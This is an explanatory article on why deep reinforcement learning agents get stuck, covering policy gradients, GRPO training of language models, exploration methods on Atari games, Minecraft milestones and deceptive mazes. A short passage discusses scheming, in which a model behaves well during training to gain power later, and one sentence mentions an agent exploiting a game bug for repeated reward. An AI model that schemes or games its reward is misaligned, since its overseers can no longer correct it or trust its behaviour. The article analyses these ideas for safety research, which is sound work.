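# Local optima and exploration failures in deep reinforcement learning

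## How reward training works and the ways it gets stuck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat world champions at Go and compete with professionals at StarCraft, and more recently to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

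Most machine learning systems train on data collected beforehand, such as labeled photographs, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting. An agent that plays badly therefore collects mostly records of bad play, and it can settle on a mediocre strategy without ever trying a better one. Researchers often say that such an agent is stuck in a local optimum, but they use the phrase for at least three different problems, and the remedy depends on which one the agent has.

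### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

An agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run through the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the average return.

A common way to do this is to follow the policy gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give several versions of the formula. The most useful one here, leaving out a sum over the steps of the episode, is:

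gradient of the average return = expected value of [ gradient of log π(a | s) × A(s, a) ]

The left side is the direction to move the parameters to raise the average return fastest. On the right, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes that action more likely. A(s, a) is the advantage, which is the expected return after taking a in s minus the average return from s. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse, with a larger change when the difference is larger.

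The expected value is an average over what the current policy does. In practice, the training program estimates it from a batch of episodes, and an action that appears in none of them adds no term to the estimate. However good that action is, its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to the other actions' probabilities.

That is why agents need exploration, which means trying actions that the current policy does not rate best. Some algorithms handle it separately, for instance by replacing a small share of the agent's actions with random ones. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) points out that policy gradient methods rely on the policy's own randomness. An agent whose policy becomes nearly certain therefore nearly stops exploring. The usual measure of this randomness is entropy, the average of −log π(a | s) over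 the actions the policy takes. With logarithms to base 2, an even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 choice has about 0.47 bits, and a policy that always takes the same action has zero.

### An agent with ten choices

Suppose an agent makes ten choices in a row, choosing "right" each time with probability p. Each "right" subtracts 0.1 from the return, and the environment adds 10 only if all ten choices are "right". This happens with probability p^10, and the expected total penalty is 10 × 0.1 × p = p. The average return is therefore 10p^10 − p, and its slope with respect to p is 100p^9 − 1.

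| p | Average return | Slope | Episodes per prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | no prize ever |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −1.00 | about 169,000 |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.80 | 1,024 |
| 0.6 | −0.54 | +0.01 | about 165 |
| 0.8 | +0.27 | +12.4 | about 9 |
| 1 | 9 | +99 | 1 |

The slope is negative below p of about 0.60 and positive above it. An agent that starts at 0.5 and follows the slope lowers p until it does nothing, for a return of 0, although p = 1 earns 9. Each step raises the average return, as it should. But every policy with p between 0 and about 0.77 earns less than doing nothing. Those policies form a low-reward region, meaning a set of policies that earn less than the current one and lie between it and a better one.

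A second difficulty is that the prize is rare. At p = 0.5 only one episode in 1,024 reaches it, and it gets rarer as the agent lowers p to avoid the penalty. With batches of 64 episodes, about 94% of batches contain no win, and the estimated slope comes out near −1, steeper than the true −0.80. In the other 6%, a single win usually raises the estimate to about +2, so training pushes p upward for that step. A lucky streak of such batches early in training could carry the agent past 0.60, where the true slope is positive and training tends to keep raising p. The average push below that point is downward, though, and winning batches quickly become rarer as p falls.

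Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) turned nearly the same problem into a standard test called "deep sea" in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. Each move to the right costs 0.01/N, and moving right at every step earns an extra 1. They say the test is hard for the two reasons just given: the small rewards lead away from the best policy, and random play succeeds once in 2^N episodes. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) says of this test that, until an agent finds the extra reward, "the move cost makes moving left look optimal everywhere". Osband and colleagues tried three algorithms on grids from 10 to 50 wide, and only Bootstrapped DQN, the one designed for efficient exploration, still performed well as the grid grew.

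The ten-choice reward is both sparse and deceptive, in the terms of *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019). A reward is sparse if it arrives only after a long run of correct actions, and deceptive if local improvements in it lead away from the best behaviour. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for finding survivors in a disaster area. The reward is sparse because survivors are few. Adding a penalty for damage to the robot seems sensible, but it may teach the robot not to explore, because early on it is much more likely to hit something than to find somebody. Agents trained on the Atari game Pitfall!, where many actions lose a few points, did learn to stand still or move about near the start.

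### Local optima, plateaus and sampling failures

Small changes to the ten-choice problem show each of the three problems separately. If we remove the cost, the average return is 10p^10. The slope is then positive for every p above zero, so there is no trap, but at p = 0.3 it is only about 0.002, a hundredth of its value at 0.5. An agent that could compute this slope exactly would be on a plateau, improving very slowly. An agent that had to estimate the slope from batches would usually have a sampling failure, because it would find no prize, every return would be zero, and its estimate would be exactly zero. If we restore the cost and give the agent the exact slope at every step, an agent that starts from p = 0.5 still ends up doing nothing, because doing nothing is a true local optimum.

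A true local optimum is a policy that every small change makes worse, though a better policy exists further away. To test for one, Ahmed and colleagues pick random directions in the space of parameters, take a small step forwards and backwards along each, and measure the return. If the return falls both ways in every direction, the policy is probably at a local optimum. If it hardly changes, the region is flat, and if it rises one way and falls by the same amount the other way, there is a slope to follow. If it rises both ways along some directions and falls both ways along others, that suggests a saddle point.

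Ahmed and colleagues applied the test to a 5 × 5 grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. The grid is small enough to compute the gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise, but about 25% of random starting points still led to the smaller reward. None of the sampled directions around that solution improved on it, and returns fell and then rose along the straight line from there to the better policy. This is good evidence of a local optimum in a tiny problem, but the test is less conclusive for large networks, where it can miss improvements that exist. As Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, random directions in a policy with very many parameters are likely to miss the few that improve it. A different path might also avoid the drop in returns along the straight line.

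On a plateau the average return is almost flat, so progress is very slow but not blocked. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines a plateau by the shape of the learning curve: at the flattest point the rate of improvement is at or just above zero, and it changes there from slowing down to speeding up. Applying this definition requires the later part of the curve. If a run was stopped while it was flat, you can't tell from the curve alone whether it was on a plateau or at a local optimum. More training might settle the question if the return starts to rise again.

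Schaul and colleagues also explain why learning from one's own behaviour tends to produce plateaus. In their simplest example, one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The size of the learning signal is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is the agent's current chance of success. If a teacher supplied the right answer instead, it would be proportional to 1 − u. The extra factor of u arises because the agent must succeed before it has a reward to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, an agent learning from its own attempts therefore gets a hundredth of the signal it would get from a teacher.

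In a sampling failure, the agent never tries the better behaviour, so the data contain no signal in its favour. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) gives a clear example. An agent starts at one end of a corridor of 15 tiles and gets a reward of 100 for reaching the other end. Its policy is a single number, the probability of choosing to go right, and each move it chooses succeeds only 30% of the time. The return has a single peak, at "always go right", and its slope is zero nowhere else. But Bolland and colleagues estimated the gradient from eight histories of 100 steps each, and the estimate is exactly zero when none of the eight reaches the end. This nearly always happens with policies that mostly go left, so the agent appears to have reached an optimum. The paper defines such a policy as locally optimal with respect to the situations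 it usually meets, which is reasonable but also shows how sampling failures came to be called local optima.

One can diagnose a sampling failure by checking whether any episode in the training record contained the better behaviour. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) turns this check into a measurement by comparing the returns of the best episodes an agent has ever produced (the top 5%, or the single best in a deterministic environment) with the average return of the policy it learned. If the two are close and both are poor, the agent lacks good data. If the best episodes are much better than the average, the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn it.

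Across a range of games and simulated robots, Berseth reports best experience two to three times better than learned performance, and concludes that failure to learn is often the larger problem. Luck can account for some of that gap, since in a game with random events the top 5% of episodes will beat the average even for an agent that has learned everything it can. But Berseth also found the gap in games without random events, where an agent could in principle replay its best episode move for move. A large gap rules out a pure sampling failure but doesn't identify what is wrong instead. For example, after a few thousand episodes at p = 0.5, the ten-choice agent will very likely have collected the prize at least once, so its best return is 9 and its average is −0.49, yet it is still heading toward a local optimum.

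### Reinforcement learning for language models

Developers train language models in much the same way. They start from a base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The model writes an attempt at a problem, and an automatic checker gives it 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and bases each attempt's advantage on its reward minus the group's mean reward. The original version then divides by the group's standard deviation, but some later versions don't. If one attempt in eight is right, the mean is 1/8, so before any such division the right attempt gets +7/8 and each wrong one gets −1/8. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0, and the problem gives no gradient except, in some versions, from a penalty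 for drifting away from a reference model, which *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) mentions and which has nothing to do with solving the problem. Researchers measure what a model can reach by repeated sampling with pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts.

Groups without any signal are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts all succeed or all fail as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With groups of eight, about two groups in three provide no signal when p = 5%, and more than 99 in 100 provide none when p = 0.1%. For a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight without signal at 44%. That figure includes problems that are too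 easy as well as ones that are too hard, so it is not the share of problems out of the model's reach.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model has to enter a passcode of coloured buttons. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained policy already got it right 60% of the time, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised that to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. The two codes are equally hard to enter. An agent that kept a list of failed codes and avoided repeating them would soon find either one, but GRPO samples each group from the current policy and keeps no such list. The result is not evidence that GRPO would fail to learn red-red-green once it sampled a success.

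Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, helps predict which situation a model is in. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but its pass@100 is about 63% if the attempts are independent. A model that scores zero even at large k is in the same situation as the red-red-green run. *DeepSeekMath*, an early use of the measure, found that reinforcement learning made the majority answer across attempts correct more often but did not improve pass@k. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding to what the model could do. The result comes from one 2024 model trained on questions it had largely seen before, so it would be rash to generalise from it.

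### The claim in two strengths

Some arguments about AI safety rely on the claim that reward-driven training cannot cross low-reward regions. The strong version of this claim is that such training can never cross them. The weaker version is that it does not cross them within a realistic amount of experience unless something other than the task reward helps.

For the ten-choice agent, the strong form is true if the agent follows the exact slope in small steps, but false if it learns from samples, since a few lucky batches can take it over the hump. The strong form can therefore be defended only for an idealised kind of training that nobody runs on a large network. The budget form is harder to judge because it depends on how rare lucky batches are, how much experience the developers can collect, and whether they have added aids such as demonstrations or a bonus for novelty.

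Evidence about one kind of failure does not necessarily apply to another. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles in which the right move was rare, and found that rarity made learning the move less likely but not impossible. Where no run had learned the move on the standard training budget, 15 of 20 did with four to eight times that budget. This fits the budget form well as far as sampling is concerned. But trying the move more often at the right moment raised the average reward from the start, so these models had no low-reward region to cross. Only a true local optimum tests the claim as stated, and a record of an agent that stopped improving is weak evidence of one until somebody has ruled out the other explanations.

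The claim matters to arguments about scheming, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's. A scheming model behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, and the policies between a scheming model and a non-scheming one might earn less reward than either. If the strong form of the claim held, training could not move a model past those policies in either direction. Under the budget form, whether training can do so depends on how much experience the model gets and on what shapes it besides the task reward.

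## Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Minecraft: games with rare rewards

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, two Atari 2600 games, became standard tests of exploration because agents that did well on most other Atari games earned nothing on them. Rewards are far apart in Montezuma's Revenge and even farther apart in Pitfall!, where a beginner also loses points while looking for them. Agents now outscore the average human player at both games, but very little of that progress came from running ordinary reward training for longer. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent reached a distant goal with the help of rewards that its designers had placed along the way.

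### Why random key presses fail

In Montezuma's Revenge the player explores a pyramid room by room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) lists the steps needed to earn the first reward, all in the first of 24 rooms: the character has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb one more ladder to a golden key.

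An agent typically picks one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second. If it picks at random, its moves mostly cancel out, and a badly timed jump loses a life. Suppose only 15 of the choices on the way to a reward matter, and half of the actions are acceptable each time. A random player would then reach the reward about once in 33,000 attempts. If the next reward needs another 15 such choices, the player would reach both about once in a billion attempts.

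The deep Q-network (DQN), which reached human level on most Atari games in 2015, explored by occasionally taking a random action instead of the one it rated best. After 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second, it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues report that later standard agents, with up to 22 billion frames (more than eleven years of play), scored 2,500 or less and never finished its first level. On Pitfall!, these agents scored 0 or less.

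Random exploration can reach the golden key by luck, but an agent that does so can still fail to find later rewards. Sasikumar trained a simpler agent that rated actions by a weighted sum of screen features and also took occasional random actions. After about 20 million frames, it collected the key consistently, for an average score of about 400. But it rarely left the first room afterwards, and when it did, it always went left and died in the laser beams there.

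### The penalties in Pitfall!

Pitfall! has 255 rooms but only 32 treasures, worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each, and the player has 20 minutes to collect them. Many rooms look almost identical but require different actions. One search method that Ecoffet and colleagues tried in 2019 visited about 22 rooms without finding any treasure.

In Pitfall!, the player loses points for touching a rolling barrel and for many other mistakes. Standing still earns 0, collecting everything earns about 112,000, and a beginner who runs around scores slightly below 0, so the standard agents learned to stay near the start. Of all the cases in this section, this one comes closest to having a low-reward region, because an agent has to get through a stage of clumsy exploration between doing nothing and collecting treasure.

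The match isn't perfect, because the agents probably had a sampling failure as well. If they never reached a treasure, removing the penalties would have taken away their reason to stand still without giving them a reason to go anywhere in particular. The same agents also failed at Montezuma's Revenge, where players lose lives for mistakes but no points.

Researchers also made the penalties weigh more than they do in the game. They usually clip every Atari reward to the range from −1 to +1 so that the same training settings suit many games. Some penalties in Pitfall! are a single point. A trip that loses one point twenty times and then finds a 2,000-point treasure gains 1,980 points in the game, but scores −19 after clipping. When Ecoffet and colleagues trained agents on routes they had already found, clipping made learning nearly impossible. Learning succeeded when they instead multiplied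 all rewards by 0.001, which kept the proportions. The training setup may therefore have created some of the low-reward region in Pitfall!

None of this shows that standing still is a true local optimum. Showing that would take a test like the one Ahmed and colleagues ran on their small grid.

### Paying the agent for novelty

The first widely used remedy was intrinsic reward, a bonus that the algorithm pays for novelty or surprise. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, contrast it with extrinsic reward, which an expert designs for the particular task. The agent then trains on a weighted sum:

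total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

The weight β sets how much novelty counts. If the bonus for reaching a new room exceeds the penalties on the way to it, moving around yields more total reward than standing still, just as a bonus above 0.1 for every "right" would remove the initial downward slope in the ten-choice example. The agent still follows its reward uphill, but it can cross the region of low task reward because the total reward there, including the bonus, is no longer low.

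One way to measure novelty is to count. In a small environment the algorithm can record how often the agent has been in each situation, N, and pay a bonus proportional to 1/√N. In an Atari game almost every exact screen is new, so nearly every count would be zero. A pseudo-count estimates how familiar a screen is from its parts. Sasikumar's version describes each screen by features that are either present or absent, such as two coloured shapes at a certain distance from each other. After t frames, it estimates the probability of a feature as

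(number of frames that contained it + ½) / (t + 1)

It multiplies the probabilities for the whole screen and scales the result by t to get the pseudo-count. A screen made of familiar features gets a high count and a small bonus, even if the agent has never seen that exact screen.

Sasikumar compared two agents that differed only in this bonus. The agent without it, which kept collecting the key, scored about 400 points. The agent with it averaged 2,745 points, visited 14 rooms and learned to time its way through the laser beams. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to DQN, and their agent averaged 3,459 points and visited 15 rooms. No earlier agent had visited more than three rooms without being tailored to the game.

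The training logs also include a case where an agent found a reward at a dead end in one room and returned to it for several episodes. Meanwhile, the novelty value of the other side of the room slowly rose, until the agent left the reward behind and explored further.

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent visits. The second network predicts less accurately on new screens than on familiar ones, so its squared error can serve as the bonus. RND did no better on Pitfall! than an agent that stands still, but it did much better than DQN on Montezuma's Revenge, where one agent that used it finished the first level in a tenth of its runs.

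Later agents combined several kinds of novelty and used far more experience. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, credit one of these, Agent57, with beating human performance on every game in the Atari benchmark, though under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. Its successor MEME and another agent, BYOL-Hindsight, both scored thousands of points on Pitfall! under the harder standard of sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. BYOL-Hindsight rewards the agent for errors in predicting what it will see next, with a correction for randomness. These results matter for the claim about low-reward regions because both agents got past the penalties while learning a policy throughout, with no saved positions to restart from. The bonus was probably the reason, since standard agents without one never scored above 0.

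A novelty bonus can also give an agent a new way to get stuck. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the classic case of an agent that finds a television showing random noise. The agent can never predict the next image, so a bonus for prediction error keeps rewarding it for watching. Sasikumar found a similar problem in Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road. With β at 0.05, the passing traffic produced so many new combinations of features that the chicken stood still and collected novelty rewards. It crossed the road when β was 0.035.

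### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested two reasons why novelty bonuses had not solved these games. They called the first detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and learns to get halfway through the western one. It then wanders by chance into the eastern maze and explores it until nothing there is new. Much of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has little reason to go back, because it has already used up the bonus along the path to the unexplored part. The network may also have forgotten how to get there.

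Derailment happens when an agent still has a reason to return to a promising place but cannot do so reliably. Most agents explore by adding random actions throughout the episode, including on the way back to places they already know. If the route takes 300 exact actions and the agent replaces 1% of them with wrong ones, it arrives about one time in 20. If it replaces 5%, it arrives about once in five million attempts. Reducing the randomness helps the agent return, but then it explores little once there.

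The 2019 paper offered detachment and derailment as hypotheses. Two years later Ecoffet and colleagues had better evidence, from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only when it succeeded. An agent with a count-based bonus never found a reward or learned to grasp the object reliably, even though it used the same description of the situation as their own method and had 50 times as much experience. They attribute this failure to derailment. A standard agent without a bonus also found no reward in a billion frames. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight later showed on Pitfall! that neither problem is an absolute barrier.

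### How Go-Explore works

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both faults. The original version does the following:

1. **Archive.** The program keeps a list of the different places the agent has reached. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 × 8 pixels with a handful of brightness levels, and it treats all screens that shrink to the same image as one "cell". For every cell it saves the state of the emulator, the actions that led there and the score so far.
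2. **Return.** It picks a cell, favouring those it has rarely visited or chosen, and loads the saved state. The agent is back at once, without having to repeat the route.
3. **Explore.** From there it takes random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character actually gets somewhere. Any new cell goes into the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one.
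4. **Make robust.** The search produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game varies slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a neural network with the route as a guide. It starts the agent near the end of the route and trains it until it scores at least as well as the route did from that point. It then moves the starting point back a little and repeats the process until the agent can play from the beginning.

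The first three steps don't use a neural network. The archive prevents detachment by keeping every place the program has saved, and loading a saved state prevents derailment because it involves no random actions.

The choice of cells greatly affects the results. In some experiments the researchers used domain knowledge to define cells by the character's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and the keys the character held. The final network still received only the screen as input. The table gives the average scores of the trained policies.

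| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, cells from shrunken screens | 43,763 | search found no treasure |
| 2019, with domain knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021, with domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, with domain knowledge, no saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The program failed on Pitfall! in 2019 because different rooms shrank to the same image, so it treated new places as ones it had already visited and stopped finding new cells. When it was given room numbers, it found all 255 rooms. The 2021 version adjusted the image size and the number of brightness levels during the search, which let it find some treasure without room numbers.

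The version without saved states returns to a cell by playing the game, using a network trained to follow the best known sequence of cells. It did worse than the version that loads saved states, but it still beat every earlier method on both games under the same rules. Remembering where to go therefore helped a great deal, even when the agent had to play its way back.

*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) added a preference for cells that border unvisited areas the archive already surrounds. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent entered these enclosed rooms sooner in five of six paired comparisons, but such rooms are rare there and the score did not change.

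### Copying the survivors

The best results without domain knowledge in the cells come from Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Their search, Go-With-Uncertainty, has no archive of cells. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for about 5 to 20 steps. When a copy's character loses a life, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of the best survivor in its group, which is the one with the highest score or, if several are tied, the one whose screen is most novel according to RND. Every 10 to 20 rounds, the group moves to the position of its best member. If all the copies in a group lose a life at once, they go back to positions a few saves earlier.

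Mhammedi and Cohan explain why copying helps with a branching maze. At each of D junctions, one branch continues towards the goal and the other leads into a trap, where four out of every six paths are dead ends. A single random walker has to choose correctly D times in a row, which happens with probability 2^−D. Now let a crowd of walkers move together, and replace each one that hits a dead end with a duplicate of a survivor. If x is the expected share of the crowd on the right path, the share after the next step is

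3x / (2(1 + 2x))

Starting from 1, this gives 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and it never falls below 1/4. A moderately large group of walkers will therefore almost certainly keep at least one on the right path, and the total work grows roughly as D log D instead of 2^D. This works because walkers die faster in the traps than on the right path. But according to the paper, one can design a maze that forces any fixed search strategy to do exponential work.

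After the search, reinforcement learning trains a policy backwards from the end of the routes, much as in Go-Explore. The starting point moves earlier if at least 20% of recent attempts match the route's score, and later otherwise. The table compares the results with those of earlier methods whose cells used no domain knowledge.

| Method | Source of exploration | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
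|---|---|---|---|
| RND | novelty bonus | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME | novelty bonus | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | novelty bonus | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
| Go-Explore | archive and saved states | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty, routes found | copying and saved states | 98,249 | 54,440 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty, trained policy | the same, then learning backwards | 196,312 | 101,972 |

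The gaps are too large to be chance, but the comparison isn't entirely even, because the methods had different amounts of training and the agents with novelty bonuses could not load saved states. Mhammedi and Cohan also gave their search some game-specific help. In Pitfall!, they switched off the 20-minute timer during the search, though not in the final evaluation. In Montezuma's Revenge, they found a bug that let the agent collect the same reward repeatedly, and they wrote a detector that killed any copy exploiting it.

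### Through the low-reward region or around it?

In Pitfall! the search treats any loss of points as death. A copy that touches a barrel disappears, and a duplicate of a survivor takes its place. Every route that the search saves is therefore free of penalties, which means that a player can collect many of the treasures without losing a point. The low-reward region consists of policies that attempt such a route clumsily, and the search never had to keep one. Collisions with barrels used some computing time but did not lower the score of the route it kept.

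Go-Explore keeps the first route it finds to any new cell, even if that route has lost points, and compares scores only when it has two routes to the same cell. Its search can therefore pass through losses on the way to a treasure. But it too compares individual routes, and it never has to prefer a policy with a lower average return.

The policy is trained only in the second phase. The agent starts just before a treasure worth thousands of points, so even a poor policy will sometimes reach it, and losing a point or two hardly matters. Mhammedi and Cohan scaled the rewards in Pitfall! instead of clipping them, and they counted an attempt as a success even if it scored 1,500 points less than the route. Once the agent succeeds from one starting point, it starts a little earlier, so at each stage it has only a little more to learn and a reward close enough to find by chance.

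The method is best described as bypassing the low-reward region. While the agent was learning the last stretch of a route, its policy might well have scored below zero from the normal start of the game, and in that sense the network's parameters may have passed through the region. But training was not measuring the return from the normal start at that point, so nothing pushed the policy back towards standing still. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight changed the reward, whereas this method changed where the agent starts. Neither approach shows that training on the game's own score from the normal start would get the policy across the region.

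### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, the player gathers materials and makes tools in a large, randomly generated world. To find a diamond, the player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. Earlier agents that found diamonds had first learned from recordings of people playing.

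In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Nature, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent, DreamerV3, that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It then trains its policy on sequences generated by the model, which gives it far more practice than playing the game alone. It has no archive of visited places and no bonus for novelty, and every episode starts from scratch in a new world.

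The agent was also rewarded for progress towards the diamond. In each episode, it earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The researchers also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough.

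These milestones made the task much easier to learn. Suppose an agent that has just obtained one item has a 1% chance of obtaining the next by chance. With a reward only for the diamond, it would succeed once in 10^24 episodes. With a reward for every item, it can learn to get the first one reliably, then look for the second from there, and so on, needing around a hundred attempts per item. Rewards are still sparse between milestones, but they are hardly deceptive, because there is no obvious low-reward region to cross. Turning planks into a tool doesn't take back the point for the planks, and losing a heart of health lowers the reward by only 0.01.

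But the milestone rewards alone were not enough. Other well-known algorithms trained on the same rewards got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, though even these agents found diamonds only in occasional episodes.

### What the task reward contributed

In the searches on Atari, the task reward did little to guide exploration. Go-With-Uncertainty ranks its copies by score first, but rewards are so rare that most copies are tied and are then ranked by novelty. When Mhammedi and Cohan replaced the novelty measure with a random choice of survivor, the search never finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, even though it still used the score, saved states and copying. The novelty measure was RND, and an agent had earlier scored about 8,000 points with RND as a reward bonus. RND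 was much more useful for choosing which saved position to continue from than as a reward for a policy to maximize, though the saved positions themselves account for some of the difference.

Training on the task reward was much more effective once a route existed, and it could turn a fragile solution into a reliable and better one. The search on each Atari game used 400 to 600 million frames, while the reinforcement learning that followed used 15 to 20 billion and roughly doubled the scores of the routes in both games. Some policies in Montezuma's Revenge learned to wait near the first room for its key to reappear, which can be faster than fetching keys from distant rooms. In the 2019 experiments with domain knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies on routes that covered three levels of Montezuma's Revenge, and the policies completed about 50 levels on average.

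In Minecraft, the task reward guided the agent throughout only because people who knew how to reach a diamond had divided the task into twelve steps. The world model then helped the agent learn more from its few successes.

The standard agents' failure on Pitfall! is still the most relevant result for the version of the claim that specifies a training budget. Guided only by the game's score, they never got above zero in up to 22 billion frames. This is strong evidence about what those agents could do with that budget, but weaker evidence about low-reward regions in general, because reward clipping had exaggerated the penalties and the agents may never have seen a treasure.

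## Rewards that point the wrong way: deceptive mazes and shaped rewards

When an agent almost never reaches a reward, an obvious remedy is to reward it for progress. This worked for the twelve milestones on the way to a Minecraft diamond, but rewards for progress can also keep an agent from learning the intended behaviour. Sometimes the intended behaviour would earn the most reward, but the agent gets stuck before finding it. In other cases an unintended behaviour earns the most, so a better learner will only find that behaviour sooner.

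### Dead ends that look like progress

The best-known demonstration of a misleading progress reward is a maze experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011). The simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that worked as a compass towards the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. The robot had a fixed amount of time, and its score was a constant minus its distance from the goal when the time ran out.

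In an open field, following this score would lead straight to the goal, but the maze has dead ends that run towards the goal and stop at a wall. Suppose a robot in one of them finishes 20 units from the goal, while the real route first leads to a point 80 units away. A network that has learned only the first part of the real route then scores 60 points less than one that steers the robot into the dead end. Networks that have learned part of the route therefore lie in a low-reward region, and a search that follows the score will discard them.

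Lehman and Stanley drew two maze maps. On the medium map, a robot must weave partway along a difficult path before it scores higher than it would in the dead ends. On the hard map, the search must pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal.

They did not train the networks by following a gradient. They used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which keeps a population of networks (250 in this case), lets the highest-scoring ones reproduce and makes random changes to the offspring, sometimes adding neurons or connections. They ran it with three different ways of scoring the robots. One was closeness to the goal. Another was novelty, which ignored the goal and measured how far a robot's final position was from those of other robots:

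novelty of x = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

The neighbours came from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they were tested. The third version, a control, gave each robot a random score. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

| Scoring rule | Medium map | Hard map |
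|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard map, rewarding robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random. The paper reports three successes for closeness in one passage and four in a later one, but the comparison holds either way. When novelty search succeeded, it needed about 35,000 robots on average. As more robots stop in a dead end, stopping there earns a lower novelty score, while a robot that stops somewhere new on the correct route scores well however far it is from the goal.

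On the medium map, however, rewarding closeness led to a solution in every run, compared with about half the runs for random scores, so it helped the search despite the dead ends. It was slower than rewarding novelty, taking about 56,000 robots on average against 18,000. Even on the hard map, closeness led to a solution in a few runs. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable amount of time, which is close to the budget form of the claim about low-reward regions. Their results support that form and contradict the strong form, at least for evolutionary search.

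It is unclear how much of this carries over to gradient training. A population contains many different networks, and one random change can greatly alter a robot's behaviour, so an offspring can by chance skip a low-scoring region that a single policy, moving in small steps, would have to cross. But NEAT uses only one score for each robot, while a policy gradient agent can use rewards from every step. Because of these differences, the three successes in 40 runs can't tell us how often deep reinforcement learning would escape from the same maze.

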